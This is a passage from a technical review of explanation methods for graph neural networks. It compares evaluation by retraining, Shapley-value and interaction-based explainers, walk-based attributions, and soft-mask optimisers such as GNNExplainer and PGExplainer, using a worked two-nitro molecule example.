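GInX-Eval goes further and fine-tunes on graphs from which the explanation itself has gone. The procedure first collects an explainer's masks for every training and test graph. It removes the top fraction $t$ of the explanation's edges from all of them, fine-tunes the model on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. With $f_t$ for the fine-tuned model and $R_i^t$ for the removed edges,

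$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f_t(G_i \setminus R_i^t) = y_i\big].$$

A high score means the model couldn't make up for what was removed. The whole procedure runs again for each value of $t$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

Fine-tuning fixed the control that had failed earlier. On BA-HouseGrid, removing edges outside the motifs no longer lowered the accuracy, while removing the motifs lowered it sharply once 10% of the edges were gone. On MUTAG, removing 90% of the edges, starting with the known explanation, lowered the accuracy by 0.25 without fine-tuning and by 0.18 with it. The difference of 0.07 is a rough estimate of how much of the original drop occurred because the altered graphs were unfamiliar to the model.

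Amara and colleagues report that several popular explainers, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, did no better than random edge scores. But random scores also did about as well as the known answer on all but one of the datasets with a known answer, so the test is weak evidence against these explainers. Amara and colleagues attribute the similar results to correlated edges, since losing a few edges of a motif can make the rest uninformative. The models were also robust to edge removal. When a random half of the edges in MUTAG were removed, the fine-tuned model still had an accuracy of 85%.

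How edges are removed matters here as well. Deleting edges, along with some nodes, lowered accuracy by on the order of 0.1, while setting the edges' weights to zero lowered it by closer to 0.01. Amara and colleagues conclude that a model can still learn from zero-weight edges because those edges remain in the graph's structure. The surviving atoms may also help explain the smaller drop, since Sarvmaili's models often kept their predicted label and confidence on molecules with no bonds at all.

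A more basic problem is that retraining examines a different model. Suppose the original model uses only nitro groups, but most mutagenic molecules in the dataset also have several fused rings. After the nitro groups are removed, the model learns to use the rings during fine-tuning. Its accuracy hardly changes, so the nitro groups get a low score even though the original model used nothing else. GInX measures whether the removed edges held information about the label that the rest of the graph can't replace, which depends on the data as much as on the model.

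What an explainer removes can also reveal a graph's label. If it removes nitro groups from mutagenic molecules and carbon bonds from the others, a retrained model can learn to tell the two classes apart by what is missing. The F-Fidelity paper raises this objection, called information leakage, against ROAR, the image method that GInX-Eval builds on. It also reports that scoring two explainers on one image dataset took 7,378 seconds with ROAR and 4,026 with F-Fidelity, and ROAR needs another round of training for each additional explainer. Amara and colleagues themselves present GInX-Eval as a way to validate other measures, not as a routine test.

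### Adapting the model while building the mask

These corrections all apply to the test, but an explainer that learns a mask also depends on the model's responses to masked graphs during learning. If those responses are unreliable, so is the feedback it learns from.

*RAW-Explainer* (2025) addresses this for models that predict missing links in knowledge graphs, which record facts as links between entities. Earlier methods trained a separate evaluator model on graphs with randomly dropped edges and used it to guide the mask. *RAW-Explainer* also uses a separate evaluator but argues against dropping edges uniformly. The explanation of a link usually lies close to the entities involved, so uniform dropping trains the evaluator on many kinds of damage it will never be given. The same could be true of molecules whose explanations are compact functional groups, though the paper's experiments concern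 links, not whole-graph labels.

*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses how the fractional weights in a soft mask can make a graph an unusual input for the model even before any edge is removed. In one example, the model classified a graph correctly, then misclassified it after its edges received weights typical of an explanation. The proposed method trains a second model, called a surrogate, to keep its predictions consistent on graphs with such weights. It repeats this training with smaller and smaller subgraphs, so that each step stays close to graphs the surrogate already handles.

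In the hand-built network, mask values of 0.6 on all four N–O bonds turned the label negative. A surrogate could learn to predict "positive" for that masked input, but the explainer would then be optimising the mask for the surrogate. Two models can make the same prediction for every whole molecule and still rely on different atoms, so matching predictions are not enough to show that the mask also explains the original model.

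## Sharing credit among nodes and edges that act together

The most direct way to score an edge is to remove it and see how much the output changes. In the two-nitro example this gives every edge a score of 0, because no single removal changes the label. Adding one edge to an empty graph and checking the label also gives every edge a score of 0, because a nitro group needs two N–O bonds.

Suppose a model answers "yes" only if a molecule contains a complete benzene ring, which has six carbon–carbon bonds. Removing any one of these bonds changes the answer, so each gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 6 even though the output changes by only 1. Adding any one bond alone to an empty graph changes nothing, so each gets a score of 0. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, reject both kinds of score because they ignore interactions between nodes. A part's contribution depends on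 which other parts are present, so a fairer score would average that contribution over many combinations of other parts.

### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a payoff among players who earn it together. To apply it to a graph, let the players be the edges (or the nodes), and let the payoff $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the players in $S$ remain. Now add the players one by one in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff at the moment it joins. With $P$ for the set of players and $n$ for their number,

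$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ come before player $i$. The Shapley value is the only division with these four properties: the shares add up to the total change in output, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player that never changes the output gets 0, and if a payoff is the sum of two others, each player's share of it is the sum of that player's shares of the other two.

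In the two-nitro example, the payoff is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The three carbon bonds never change the label, so they get 0, and only the 24 orders of the four N–O bonds matter. O1–N1 turns the label positive in six of these orders. In two of them it comes second, after O2–N1, and in the other four it comes third, after O2–N1 and one bond from the right-hand group. Its share is therefore 6/24, or 1/4, and by symmetry every other N–O bond also gets 1/4. In the benzene example, each ring bond gets 1/6.

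The credit each bond gets also depends on the payoff. If the payoff is the network's pooled number instead of the label, each N–O bond gets 1/2, because a complete group adds 1 whether or not the other group is there. The groups are redundant only for the label, because either one is enough to pass the threshold.

An explanation subgraph still has to be chosen using these shares. If it may contain two bonds, every pair of N–O bonds has the same total, 1/2, but only two of the six pairs form a nitro group. The other four take one bond from each group and get a negative label. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) object more generally that adding up the scores of single nodes doesn't capture how the nodes of a motif work together, and that the top-scoring nodes may be scattered across the graph.

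### A group as a single player

One reply is to treat a candidate subgraph as a single player and compute its Shapley value alongside the remaining edges or atoms.

| Single player | Other players | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| One N–O bond | Edges | 1/4 |
| One nitro group | Edges | 2/3 |
| One N–O bond from each group | Edges | 2/3 |
| One nitro group | Atoms | 3/4 |
| Both nitro groups | Edges or atoms | 1 |

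The left nitro group's score rises from 2/3 to 3/4 when the other players are atoms instead of edges, although the model and the group are the same. The left group changes the label when it joins, unless all parts of the right group joined earlier. With edges as players, the right group has two bonds, and both join before the left group in a third of the orders. With atoms as players, it has three parts (N2, O3 and O4), and all three join before the left group in a quarter of the orders.

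It isn't always clear which parts of a graph to use as players. Patel and Ganguly (2026), in *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, use edges to explain how a GNN classifies sprays of particles, because each edge in one of their graph representations links a parent to a child in a sequence of particle splittings. In a molecule, both atoms and bonds have a physical meaning.

The tie at 2/3 comes from averaging over the positions in which a group can join. The change in payoff tests sufficiency when the group joins first and necessity when it joins last. A nitro group passes only the sufficiency test, while a pair with one bond from each nitro group passes only the necessity test. Both also pass when they join in the middle, so their averages are equal.

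An edge mask scores 1 here only if it passes both tests, meaning it is one of the 40 masks that satisfy CF²'s two conditions. The whole graph is one of them, so a search for the highest score needs a size limit, and the limit largely determines the result. With a limit of two bonds, all six pairs of N–O bonds tie. With a limit of three, the best masks are one complete nitro group plus one bond from the other. Both complete groups fit only with a limit of at least four, and even then they tie for first place with other masks.

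### SubgraphX

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which treats each candidate subgraph as a single player and searches for the one with the highest Shapley value. SubgraphX considers only connected sets of nodes up to a chosen size, together with every edge between them.

There are usually too many candidates to check, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. The root of the search tree is the whole graph, and each branch removes one node with its edges. If the graph falls apart, only the largest piece remains. In the two-nitro graph, removing C1 leaves the right nitro group attached to C2, and removing C2 next leaves the nitro group alone. A pass ends when the subgraph is small enough. At each step, the search takes the branch $a$ with the highest value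 of

$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}.$$

Here $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph that the branch leads to, $C(a)$ is the number of earlier passes through the branch, and $Q(a)$ is the average final score of those passes. The second term shrinks as a branch is visited more, so early passes spread out and later passes return to branches that led to good subgraphs. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms and was 5 or 10 in the experiments. After 20 passes, SubgraphX returns the best of the small subgraphs it reached.

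The search also skips many branches, because only 12 nodes are candidates for removal at each step, either those with the fewest neighbours or those with the most. On 50 molecules from BBBP, starting with the nodes with the most neighbours took 21.5 seconds per molecule and gave a probability-based Fid+ of 0.61, while starting with those with the fewest took 107.2 seconds and gave 0.66. This fidelity score doesn't measure sufficiency.

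Computing each score exactly would also take too long, so SubgraphX averages over 100 random sets of other players, drawn only from nodes within $L$ steps of the candidate, where $L$ is the number of layers. It sets the features of absent nodes to zero, and nodes beyond $L$ steps are always absent.

This shortcut can hide redundancy. Suppose a three-layer network follows the two-nitro rule. O3 and O4 are four steps from N1, so their features are zero in every sample and the right group is never complete. As a result, the left group scores 1 instead of 3/4. Adding C1 to the candidate brings the whole molecule within three steps, and the score falls to 3/4, although carbon has no effect on the label.

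The Shapley value's properties, which Yuan and colleagues argue guarantee correct and fair explanations, apply within a single game, but SubgraphX sets up a new game for every candidate. With edges as the other players, the left and right groups each get 2/3 in their own games, and the total of 4/3 exceeds the whole output. The properties also don't show that the highest-scoring candidate is the right explanation.

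SubgraphX had the highest fidelity in five of six experiments, at similar explanation sizes. The table shows a separate comparison on 50 molecules from BBBP.

| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the 11-fold gain over the second row to their approximation, but most of it could come from SubgraphX drawing only 100 samples per score, compared with 1,000 for the version in the second row. The similar fidelity does suggest that ignoring distant nodes did little harm on these molecules.

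### Letting only connected parts cooperate

The Shapley value averages over every set of players, including sets scattered across the graph. Zhang and colleagues object to this, giving the example of a sentence that a model classifies as positive, "is still quite good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". The graph links "not" to "bad", and "bad" to "good". Some sets in the average contain "not" and "good" without "bad", and these lower the score of "good", although "not" does not apply to "good" in the sentence.

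Their explainer, GStarX, uses the Hamiache–Navarro value, which passes credit between neighbours. In each round, a connected set $S$ receives a small fraction $\tau$ of the extra payoff it creates with each neighbour $j$:

$$v^*(S) = v(S) + \tau \sum_j \big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) - v(\{j\})\big].$$

A disconnected set receives the sum of its pieces' new payoffs. The rounds continue until the payoffs stop changing, and the final payoff of each single node is its score. In the two-nitro example, O1 and N1 together receive $\tau$ in the first round, because adding O2 completes the group. In the second round, N1 alone receives $2\tau^2$, with $\tau^2$ coming through each oxygen, while O1 receives $\tau^2$. The central atom therefore has more credit than its neighbours after two rounds, whereas the Shapley value gives all six atoms of the two groups 1/6 each.

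GStarX then keeps the top-scoring nodes whether or not they are connected, so unlike SubgraphX it can return both nitro groups and nothing else. It had the best combined fidelity on four of the six datasets tested, with an average of 0.573 against 0.557 for SubgraphX. That lead is small on a scale where an explanation gets 0.5 if the prediction stays the same both when only the explanation is kept and when it is removed. The lead was largest on MUTAG (0.617 against 0.525), but that test set had only 20 molecules.

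For one MUTAG molecule, GStarX selected only the oxygens of the nitro groups, and the model's predicted probability of "mutagenic" was 0.234 higher for these atoms alone than for the whole molecule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model needs only the oxygens. The increase might have another cause, since oxygens without bonds form a graph unlike those the model was trained on, and mean pooling gives them more weight if the test deletes the carbons.

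The Myerson value is an older way to take connections into account. It sets the payoff of a disconnected set to the sum of its pieces' payoffs and then computes ordinary Shapley values. This works poorly with a yes-or-no payoff. In the two-nitro example, the two groups without the carbons are separate pieces with a payoff of 1 each, or 2 in total. Adding C1 and C2 joins them into one molecule with a payoff of 1. Each carbon therefore gets −1/8, even though the network ignores carbon. If the payoff is instead the pooled number, which adds up across pieces, the carbons get 0.

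Zhang and colleagues object to the Myerson value for a different reason. It requires that cutting an edge change the scores of both its end nodes by the same amount. But cutting the edge between "quite" and "good" should change the score of "quite" much more, because "quite" means little alone.

Bui and colleagues extend the Myerson value from single nodes to pairs. Their explainer, MAGE, scores each pair of nodes by how much the two contribute together, then searches for several separate connected motifs whose internal pairs have the highest total score. If the payoff is the pooled number, each pair of atoms within a nitro group scores 1/3 and every other pair scores 0. If the search may return two motifs with six atoms in total, the best answer is both nitro groups. The total can also be negative, so MAGE can find motifs that lower the prediction. Across ten datasets, its explanations were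 up to 27.55% more accurate than those from the best of seven other explainers. MAGE computes the pair scores only once per graph, while SubgraphX needs new Shapley values for each candidate.

### Equal shares and hidden redundancy

A share of 1/4 for each N–O bond doesn't show that one nitro group can replace the other. The shares would be the same if the model required all four bonds, or if any one of them were enough. But cutting one bond changes the label only if the model requires all four.

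Interaction indices tell these models apart. For two players $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of others, the joint effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this over the possible sets $T$, first within each size and then across sizes. A positive value means the two contribute more together than separately, and a negative value means their contributions overlap.

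| Rule for a positive label | Each N–O bond | Two bonds, same group | Two bonds, different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete nitro group | 1/4 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| All four N–O bonds | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Any one N–O bond | 1/4 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

For larger sets, the Möbius interaction measures the part of the payoff that a set achieves only as a whole:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

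Under the two-nitro rule, this is 1 for the two N–O bonds on the left, 1 for the two on the right, −1 for all four together and 0 for every other set. The −1 reflects redundancy, since two groups don't make the label any more positive than one. The Shapley value divides each of these numbers equally among the bonds in the set, so each N–O bond gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and these scores no longer show the redundancy separately.

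The drawback is the number of sets, about a billion for a molecule with 30 atoms. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, show that most of them can be skipped if the pooling step and the output layer are linear, such as a sum followed by a weighted total. Each node's final vector depends only on nodes within $L$ steps, and a linear output is a sum of separate contributions from these vectors. A set of nodes can therefore have a non-zero Möbius interaction only if it fits inside the $L$-step neighbourhood of some node. For the pooled number of the hand-built network, this leaves 36 of the 256 sets of atoms.

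The GraphSHAP-IQ algorithm runs the model once for each remaining set, replacing the features of absent atoms with the average over the molecule. For one mutagenic molecule with 30 atoms, it needed 7,693 runs. The largest contributions came from interactions along the bonds of the NO₂ groups, not from the nitrogen atoms alone. In a 21-atom molecule containing benzene, the largest positive Möbius interaction belonged to the six atoms of the ring. The reduction in model runs shrinks as networks get deeper, because the neighbourhoods grow. On a dataset of mutagenic molecules, it fell from a factor of roughly 100,000 with one layer to 100 with three.

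The label doesn't meet the linearity condition, because it comes from a threshold, which isn't linear. In the two-nitro example, the redundancy is an interaction among all six atoms of the two groups, and no one-step neighbourhood contains all six. GraphSHAP-IQ could explain the pooled number exactly, but the groups don't interact in that number, so the explanation would not show that either group alone is enough for the label.

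Muschalik and colleagues found such long-range interactions in a GCN with a non-linear output network, although the scores for single atoms and pairs were similar to those of a linear version. They warn that many Shapley-based explainers, including SubgraphX, assume these interactions are negligible.

### Grouping edges before scoring them

SeeExplainer, a method from July 2026, groups edges in advance to avoid computing their interactions. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* uses the nitro group as a motivating example, because its combined effect can exceed the sum of its bonds' separate effects.

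The method picks the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most neighbours as centres, where $n$ is the number of nodes, and assigns every other node to a centre by spreading outwards along the edges. It then splits a group around its two best-connected nodes if the two parts' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the whole group's ratio. Finally, it removes each group and each edge between groups in turn, and keeps those whose removal lowers the model's raw score by more than removing a single edge does on average.

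In the two-nitro graph, $\sqrt{8}$ rounds down to two, so the centres are N1 and N2. Each centre's group contains a nitro group and its neighbouring carbon, and neither splits further. Removing either group lowers the pooled number by 1, which is more than the average of 4/7 for a single bond, so the explanation keeps both. Removing C1–C2 has no effect, so the explanation leaves it out. The explanation correctly includes both nitro groups, but it also includes two carbon–nitrogen bonds that the network does not use.

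The grouping depends only on the shape of the graph, so two models that respond to different motifs get the same groups. The scoring step also removes one group at a time, which brings back redundancy. If the payoff were the label, removing either half of the two-nitro graph would leave the label unchanged, and SeeExplainer would return an empty explanation.

SeeExplainer had the highest overall fidelity on all ten datasets, for both GIN and GCN models. With a GIN on MUTAG, it scored 64.2, against 41.3 for the next best explainer. The comparison did not include SubgraphX or GStarX. The other explainers used fixed target sizes, between 10% and 50% of the graph, while SeeExplainer determined its own size and returned the same subgraph every time. Some of its lead may come from larger explanations.

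### Walks and message flows

Sometimes the right unit for an explanation is the route a message takes, rather than a single node or edge. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic jam at a crossroads, where cars arrive by two roads and leave by two others. An explanation that marks all four roads doesn't show where the cars from each road go, so a planner can't tell which two roads an overpass should connect.

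In a GNN with $L$ layers, a route is a sequence of $L+1$ nodes, one for the input and one for each layer. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, call such a sequence a walk. Their method, GNN-LRP, works backwards from the output, dividing each value among the messages that produced it in proportion to their contributions. In the hand-built network, the value 1 at N1 comes equally from O1 and O2, so the walks O1→N1 and O2→N1 get 1/2 each.

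A simpler variant multiplies each connection by the rate at which the output changes with it. This assigns 1 to each of the four oxygen-to-nitrogen walks. The total is 4, although the output is 2, because the variant doesn't account for the 1 that the update subtracts at each nitrogen. Schnake and colleagues mention such constants as a reason to prefer GNN-LRP.

A subgraph's score is the sum of the scores of the walks that stay inside it. This captures joint effects along a path, such as a negation that reaches one word through another, but not joint effects between messages that arrive at the same node in the same layer. In the hand-built network, a nitro group scores 1, but so does a pair of N–O bonds taken from two different nitro groups, even though that pair gets a negative label.

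Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by adding or removing nodes in the order given by the scores and tracking the model's output. GNN-LRP did better than GNNExplainer on three models trained on synthetic graphs. On a model that classified the sentiment of sentences, GNN-LRP did better when removing nodes and slightly worse when adding them.

The number of walks grows quickly with depth. The two-nitro graph has 22 walks for one layer, 66 for two and 196 for three, including walks with steps that stay at the same atom. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* gives a method that computes a subgraph's score by combining partial sums layer by layer, which avoids listing every walk. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar technique to find the highest-scoring walks. The search is exact for walks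 through individual neurons and approximate for walks through nodes.

Gui and colleagues criticise GNN-LRP because methods of its type may not respond enough to changes in the model's parameters. FlowX treats the routes, which they call message flows, as players and estimates their Shapley values. But it cannot remove one flow by itself, because the smallest removable part is an edge in a single layer, and cutting that edge stops every flow that uses it. FlowX therefore uses the estimates only as a starting point, then trains the flow scores to find either sufficient or necessary explanations.

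A node or edge mask cannot represent scores for individual walks or flows. Adding up the scores of all the walks or flows that pass through each node or edge gives a mask, but discards their routes. Schnake and colleagues point out that summing walk scores by starting node gives the same result as an earlier method that scores only nodes.

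## Computing a mask and cutting it to yes or no

A graph with $|E|$ edges has $2^{|E|}$ edge masks. If one run of the model takes a millisecond, trying every mask takes about 12 days for a molecule with 30 bonds and 37 million years for one with 60. SubgraphX, from Yuan and colleagues, avoids this by searching only some of the masks. Most explainers instead give each edge a number between 0 and 1, adjust all the numbers together, and cut them to yes or no at the end.

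### From mutual information to a soft mask

GNNExplainer was the first general explainer of this kind. Ying and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written $H$, which is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. With $Y$ for the label, the aim is to find

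$$\max_R\; MI(Y, R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = R).$$

The trained model is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is the same for every subgraph. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid G = R)$, the entropy of the model's output when its input is $R$ alone.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. Suppose a model gives a molecule an 80% chance of being mutagenic, and gives an empty graph a 95% chance of not being mutagenic. The entropy is 0.72 bits for the molecule and 0.29 bits for the empty graph, so minimising entropy would select the empty graph, although it gets the opposite label. In practice, Ying and colleagues instead minimise $-\log P(\hat y \mid G = R)$, which is low only if the subgraph gets the label $\hat y$ with high probability.

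Neither formula reduces the number of candidates. Ying and colleagues therefore replace the single subgraph with a random one, in which each edge survives independently with its own probability, and look for the probabilities that minimise the expected entropy. Computing that expectation exactly would still take one run per subgraph. So instead of averaging the entropy over the subgraphs, they average the subgraphs and compute the entropy once:

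$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid G = R)\big] \;\longrightarrow\; H\big(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}[R]\big).$$

Averaging over random hard masks gives a soft mask, in which an edge kept with probability 0.7 has a weight of 0.7.

This is the weak step in the derivation. It relies on Jensen's inequality, a theorem about convex functions, whose curves bend upwards. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, but defend the step by reporting that the method often found good explanations in experiments anyway. They also seem to have the direction of the bound wrong. They call the right-hand side an upper bound, which would mean that lowering it limits the left-hand side. But for a convex function, Jensen's inequality makes it a lower bound, so even if the assumption held, a low value on the right wouldn't guarantee a low value on the left.

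In practice, GNNExplainer learns a table $M$ with one unrestricted number per edge. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and multiplying by the adjacency matrix $A$ ensures that only existing edges count. With penalties for size and for undecided values, the method minimises

$$-\log P\big(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \lambda \sum_e m_e - \mu \sum_e \big[m_e \log m_e + (1 - m_e)\log(1 - m_e)\big],$$

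where $m_e$ is the entry of $\sigma(M)$ for edge $e$. The size penalty charges for every unit of mask value. The last term is the entropy of each mask value, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes the values towards a clear yes or no. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how the total would change with each entry of $M$ and moves every entry a little in the direction that lowers it. At the end, a threshold removes the edges with low values.

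GNNExplainer can learn a mask for the node features at the same time. It replaces masked features with values drawn from the data, because an important feature may already be zero, and setting it to zero would then change nothing.

### The average graph and the average prediction

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, give a name to the quantity that the soft graph is supposed to stand in for. The multilinear extension is the expected output over random hard subgraphs. If $f(R)$ is the output for subgraph $R$ and edge $e$ survives with probability $\alpha_e$, it is

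$$F(\alpha) = \sum_{R \subseteq G} f(R) \prod_{e \in R} \alpha_e \prod_{e \notin R} (1 - \alpha_e).$$

$F$ is called multilinear because it is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed. The sum has $2^{|E|}$ terms, whereas the soft graph needs only one run of the model. Chen and colleagues study models that select their own subgraph, but GNNExplainer also uses the soft graph in place of the sum.

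To see the difference, suppose the edges O1–N1 and O2–N1 in the hand-built network for the two-nitro example each survive with probability 0.6.

| Bonds that survive | Probability | Value at N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.36 | 1 |
| O1–N1 only | 0.24 | 0 |
| O2–N1 only | 0.24 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0 |

The expected value at N1 is 0.36, but on the soft graph N1 receives 0.6 + 0.6 and the update subtracts 1, which leaves 0.2. If all four N–O bonds have the value 0.6, the soft graph gets a negative label, as the first section showed, but 59% of the random hard subgraphs contain a complete nitro group and get a positive label.

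Chen and colleagues prove that the gap arises even when the update doesn't replace negative results with 0, in a GNN with two or more purely linear layers. For example, suppose each edge in a chain a–b–c survives with probability 1/2. Every node starts with the value 1, each of two layers replaces a node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values, and pooling adds up the final values. The output is then the number of two-step walks in the graph. There are six walks when both edges survive, two when one does and none when neither does, so the average is (6 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4, or 2.5. On the soft graph, each of the six walks counts as 1/2 × 1/2, so the output is 1.5.

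The difference comes from the four walks that cross an edge and come straight back, such as a–b–a. Such a walk needs only one edge, so it exists with probability 1/2. In the soft graph, the walk's value is the edge's weight squared, which is 1/4.

The gap also affects the loss that GNNExplainer minimises. In the two-nitro example, when all four N–O bonds have the value 0.6, $-\log P(\text{positive})$ is 0.74 on the soft graph but averages 0.64 over hard subgraphs. At 0.9 the order reverses, with 0.29 on the soft graph and an average of 0.31 over hard subgraphs. So even for a network this simple, the soft loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the average hard loss.

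An explainer can estimate the true average by drawing random hard subgraphs and running the model on each. Chen and colleagues tried 10 and 100 draws, which is far fewer than $2^{|E|}$ but makes each search step take 10 or 100 times as much computation.

### Where the descent starts

Gradient descent can also stop at a low point that isn't the lowest. Suppose GNNExplainer's loss for the two-nitro example has a size penalty of 0.1 per bond and no entropy penalty. The loss is then 0.60 for a mask that keeps both nitro groups, 0.67 for one group and 0.97 for no bonds. Keeping both groups is best, but the descent can end at any of the three masks.

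The starting values determine which explanation the descent reaches, because a nitrogen contributes nothing until its two N–O values add up to more than 1. If the values start at 0.6 and 0.5 on the left and at 0.5 and 0.4 on the right, raising the left-hand values a little improves the prediction, so they climb towards 1. Raising the right-hand values a little does nothing, so the size penalty shrinks them to 0. The explanation is then the left nitro group, and swapping the starting values gives the right nitro group instead. If both sums start above 1, the explanation includes both groups, and if neither does, every value shrinks to 0.

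Di Mauro and colleagues found that this kind of instability is common in trained models. They ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph, with 100 steps per run, and the restarts often gave weakly correlated rankings of the edges. In a separate pilot, the top-ranked edges also differed substantially, which suggests that the instability isn't limited to irrelevant edges, whose order means little. The pilot's rankings could not be certified as converged at any number of steps up to 1,600, so more steps alone may not fix the problem. Sarvmaili's random restarts also produced masks that shared few edges.

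The disagreement between runs can be easy to see. In *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran GNNExplainer twice on the graph of a sentence, labelled positive, about the film *Sweet Home Alabama*. One run picked out "definitely win some hearts". The other picked out "win academy awards", although the sentence says the film won't win any.

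Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which only requires the explanation to get the same label as the whole graph. Several subgraphs can do that, and some may get the label only because they are unlike anything in the training data. They add a term that keeps the explanation's internal vectors close to those of the whole graph. In the two-nitro example, the pooled number is 2 for the whole graph and for both nitro groups together, but 1 for a single group, so the term would favour both groups. It wouldn't break the tie with max pooling, where one group and two groups both give 1.

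Restarts can disagree without either mask being wrong. The left and right nitro groups are each sufficient for the prediction, so an explainer that returns one group in one run and the other in the next has given two correct but incomplete answers. To distinguish this from a failed search, we have to run the model on each mask.

### One network for many graphs

GNNExplainer learns a new mask from scratch for every graph. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small network to score the edges of any graph. For an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, this network takes the two nodes' vectors from the GNN's last layer and outputs a number $\omega_{uv}$. The edge's probability of belonging to the explanation is $\sigma(\omega_{uv})$.

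During training, PGExplainer draws random edge values. Drawing zeros and ones would leave gradient descent with no slope to follow, so it uses a smooth substitute:

$$\hat e_{uv} = \sigma\Big(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1 - \varepsilon) + \omega_{uv}}{\tau}\Big), \qquad \varepsilon \text{ uniform between 0 and 1.}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the edge values are to 0 or 1. An edge with $\omega = 1$ has a probability of 0.73. For the draw $\varepsilon = 0.2$, its value is 0.40 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.1$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the values are 0.73 and 0.99995. A low temperature therefore gives the GNN nearly hard subgraphs, which reduces the problem with average graphs. But the slope with respect to $\omega$ is $\hat e(1 - \hat e)/\tau$, so values that are almost 0 or 1 give very little information about how to adjust $\omega$.

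The training compares the GNN's output on each sampled subgraph with its output on the full graph. Over graphs $G_i$, samples $k$ and labels $c$, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_k \sum_c P(c \mid G_i)\, \log P\big(c \mid \hat R_i^{(k)}\big),$$

along with penalties for size and undecided values like those in GNNExplainer. Without the penalties, the minimum is where the subgraph gives every label the same probability as the full graph. GNNExplainer's loss differs here, because it keeps falling as the predicted label's probability rises, even beyond the original. If removing a part of the graph that argues against the label makes the model more confident, GNNExplainer's loss rewards the removal and PGExplainer's doesn't.

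Once trained, PGExplainer scores each edge of a new graph once, whereas GNNExplainer has to run a full optimisation. Luo and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 108 times. PGExplainer also gives a graph the same scores every time, unless it is retrained. In the two-nitro graph, N1 and N2 have identical vectors, so the two nitro groups must get the same scores, and no starting value can favour the left one.

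The drawback is that each bond's score depends only on the vectors of its two atoms. The hand-built network assigns 1 to N1 and 0 to both O1 and C1, so PGExplainer's network receives the same pair of numbers for the bonds O1–N1 and N1–C1. Training cannot make it score them differently, although only one of them affects the prediction. A trained GNN has many numbers per atom and will usually represent oxygen and carbon differently, but its last layer may not preserve every distinction an earlier layer used.

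Luo and colleagues argue that training on many graphs gives PGExplainer a more global view of the model. In their example molecule from MUTAG, GNNExplainer marked the carbon rings and part of a nitro group, while PGExplainer marked both nitro groups. Carbon rings are common in both classes, so training across molecules would tend to teach the network to score them low. It could also make the network worse at finding explanations that apply to only a few molecules.

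### Building a hard mask one piece at a time

Zorro avoids soft masks altogether. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *Zorro*, designed it for node labels, and it selects nodes and features, not edges. It keeps the selected values, fills in the rest at random, and checks how often the prediction survives. With $X$ for the features, $Z$ for random values and $M_S$ for the mask of the selection $S$, the score is

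$$F(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[g(X \odot M_S + Z \odot (1 - M_S)) = g(X)\big]\Big].$$

Funke and colleagues prefer random values to zeros because an explanation may preserve the prediction only by luck when all other features are set to zero. In their example, a node's label is 1 if the features of four nodes add up to at least 0. With all features at zero the sum is 0, so even an empty explanation keeps the label, but changing one feature to −1 changes the label. On three citation datasets with four types of GNN, an empty explanation also kept the label for between 11% and 50% of nodes.

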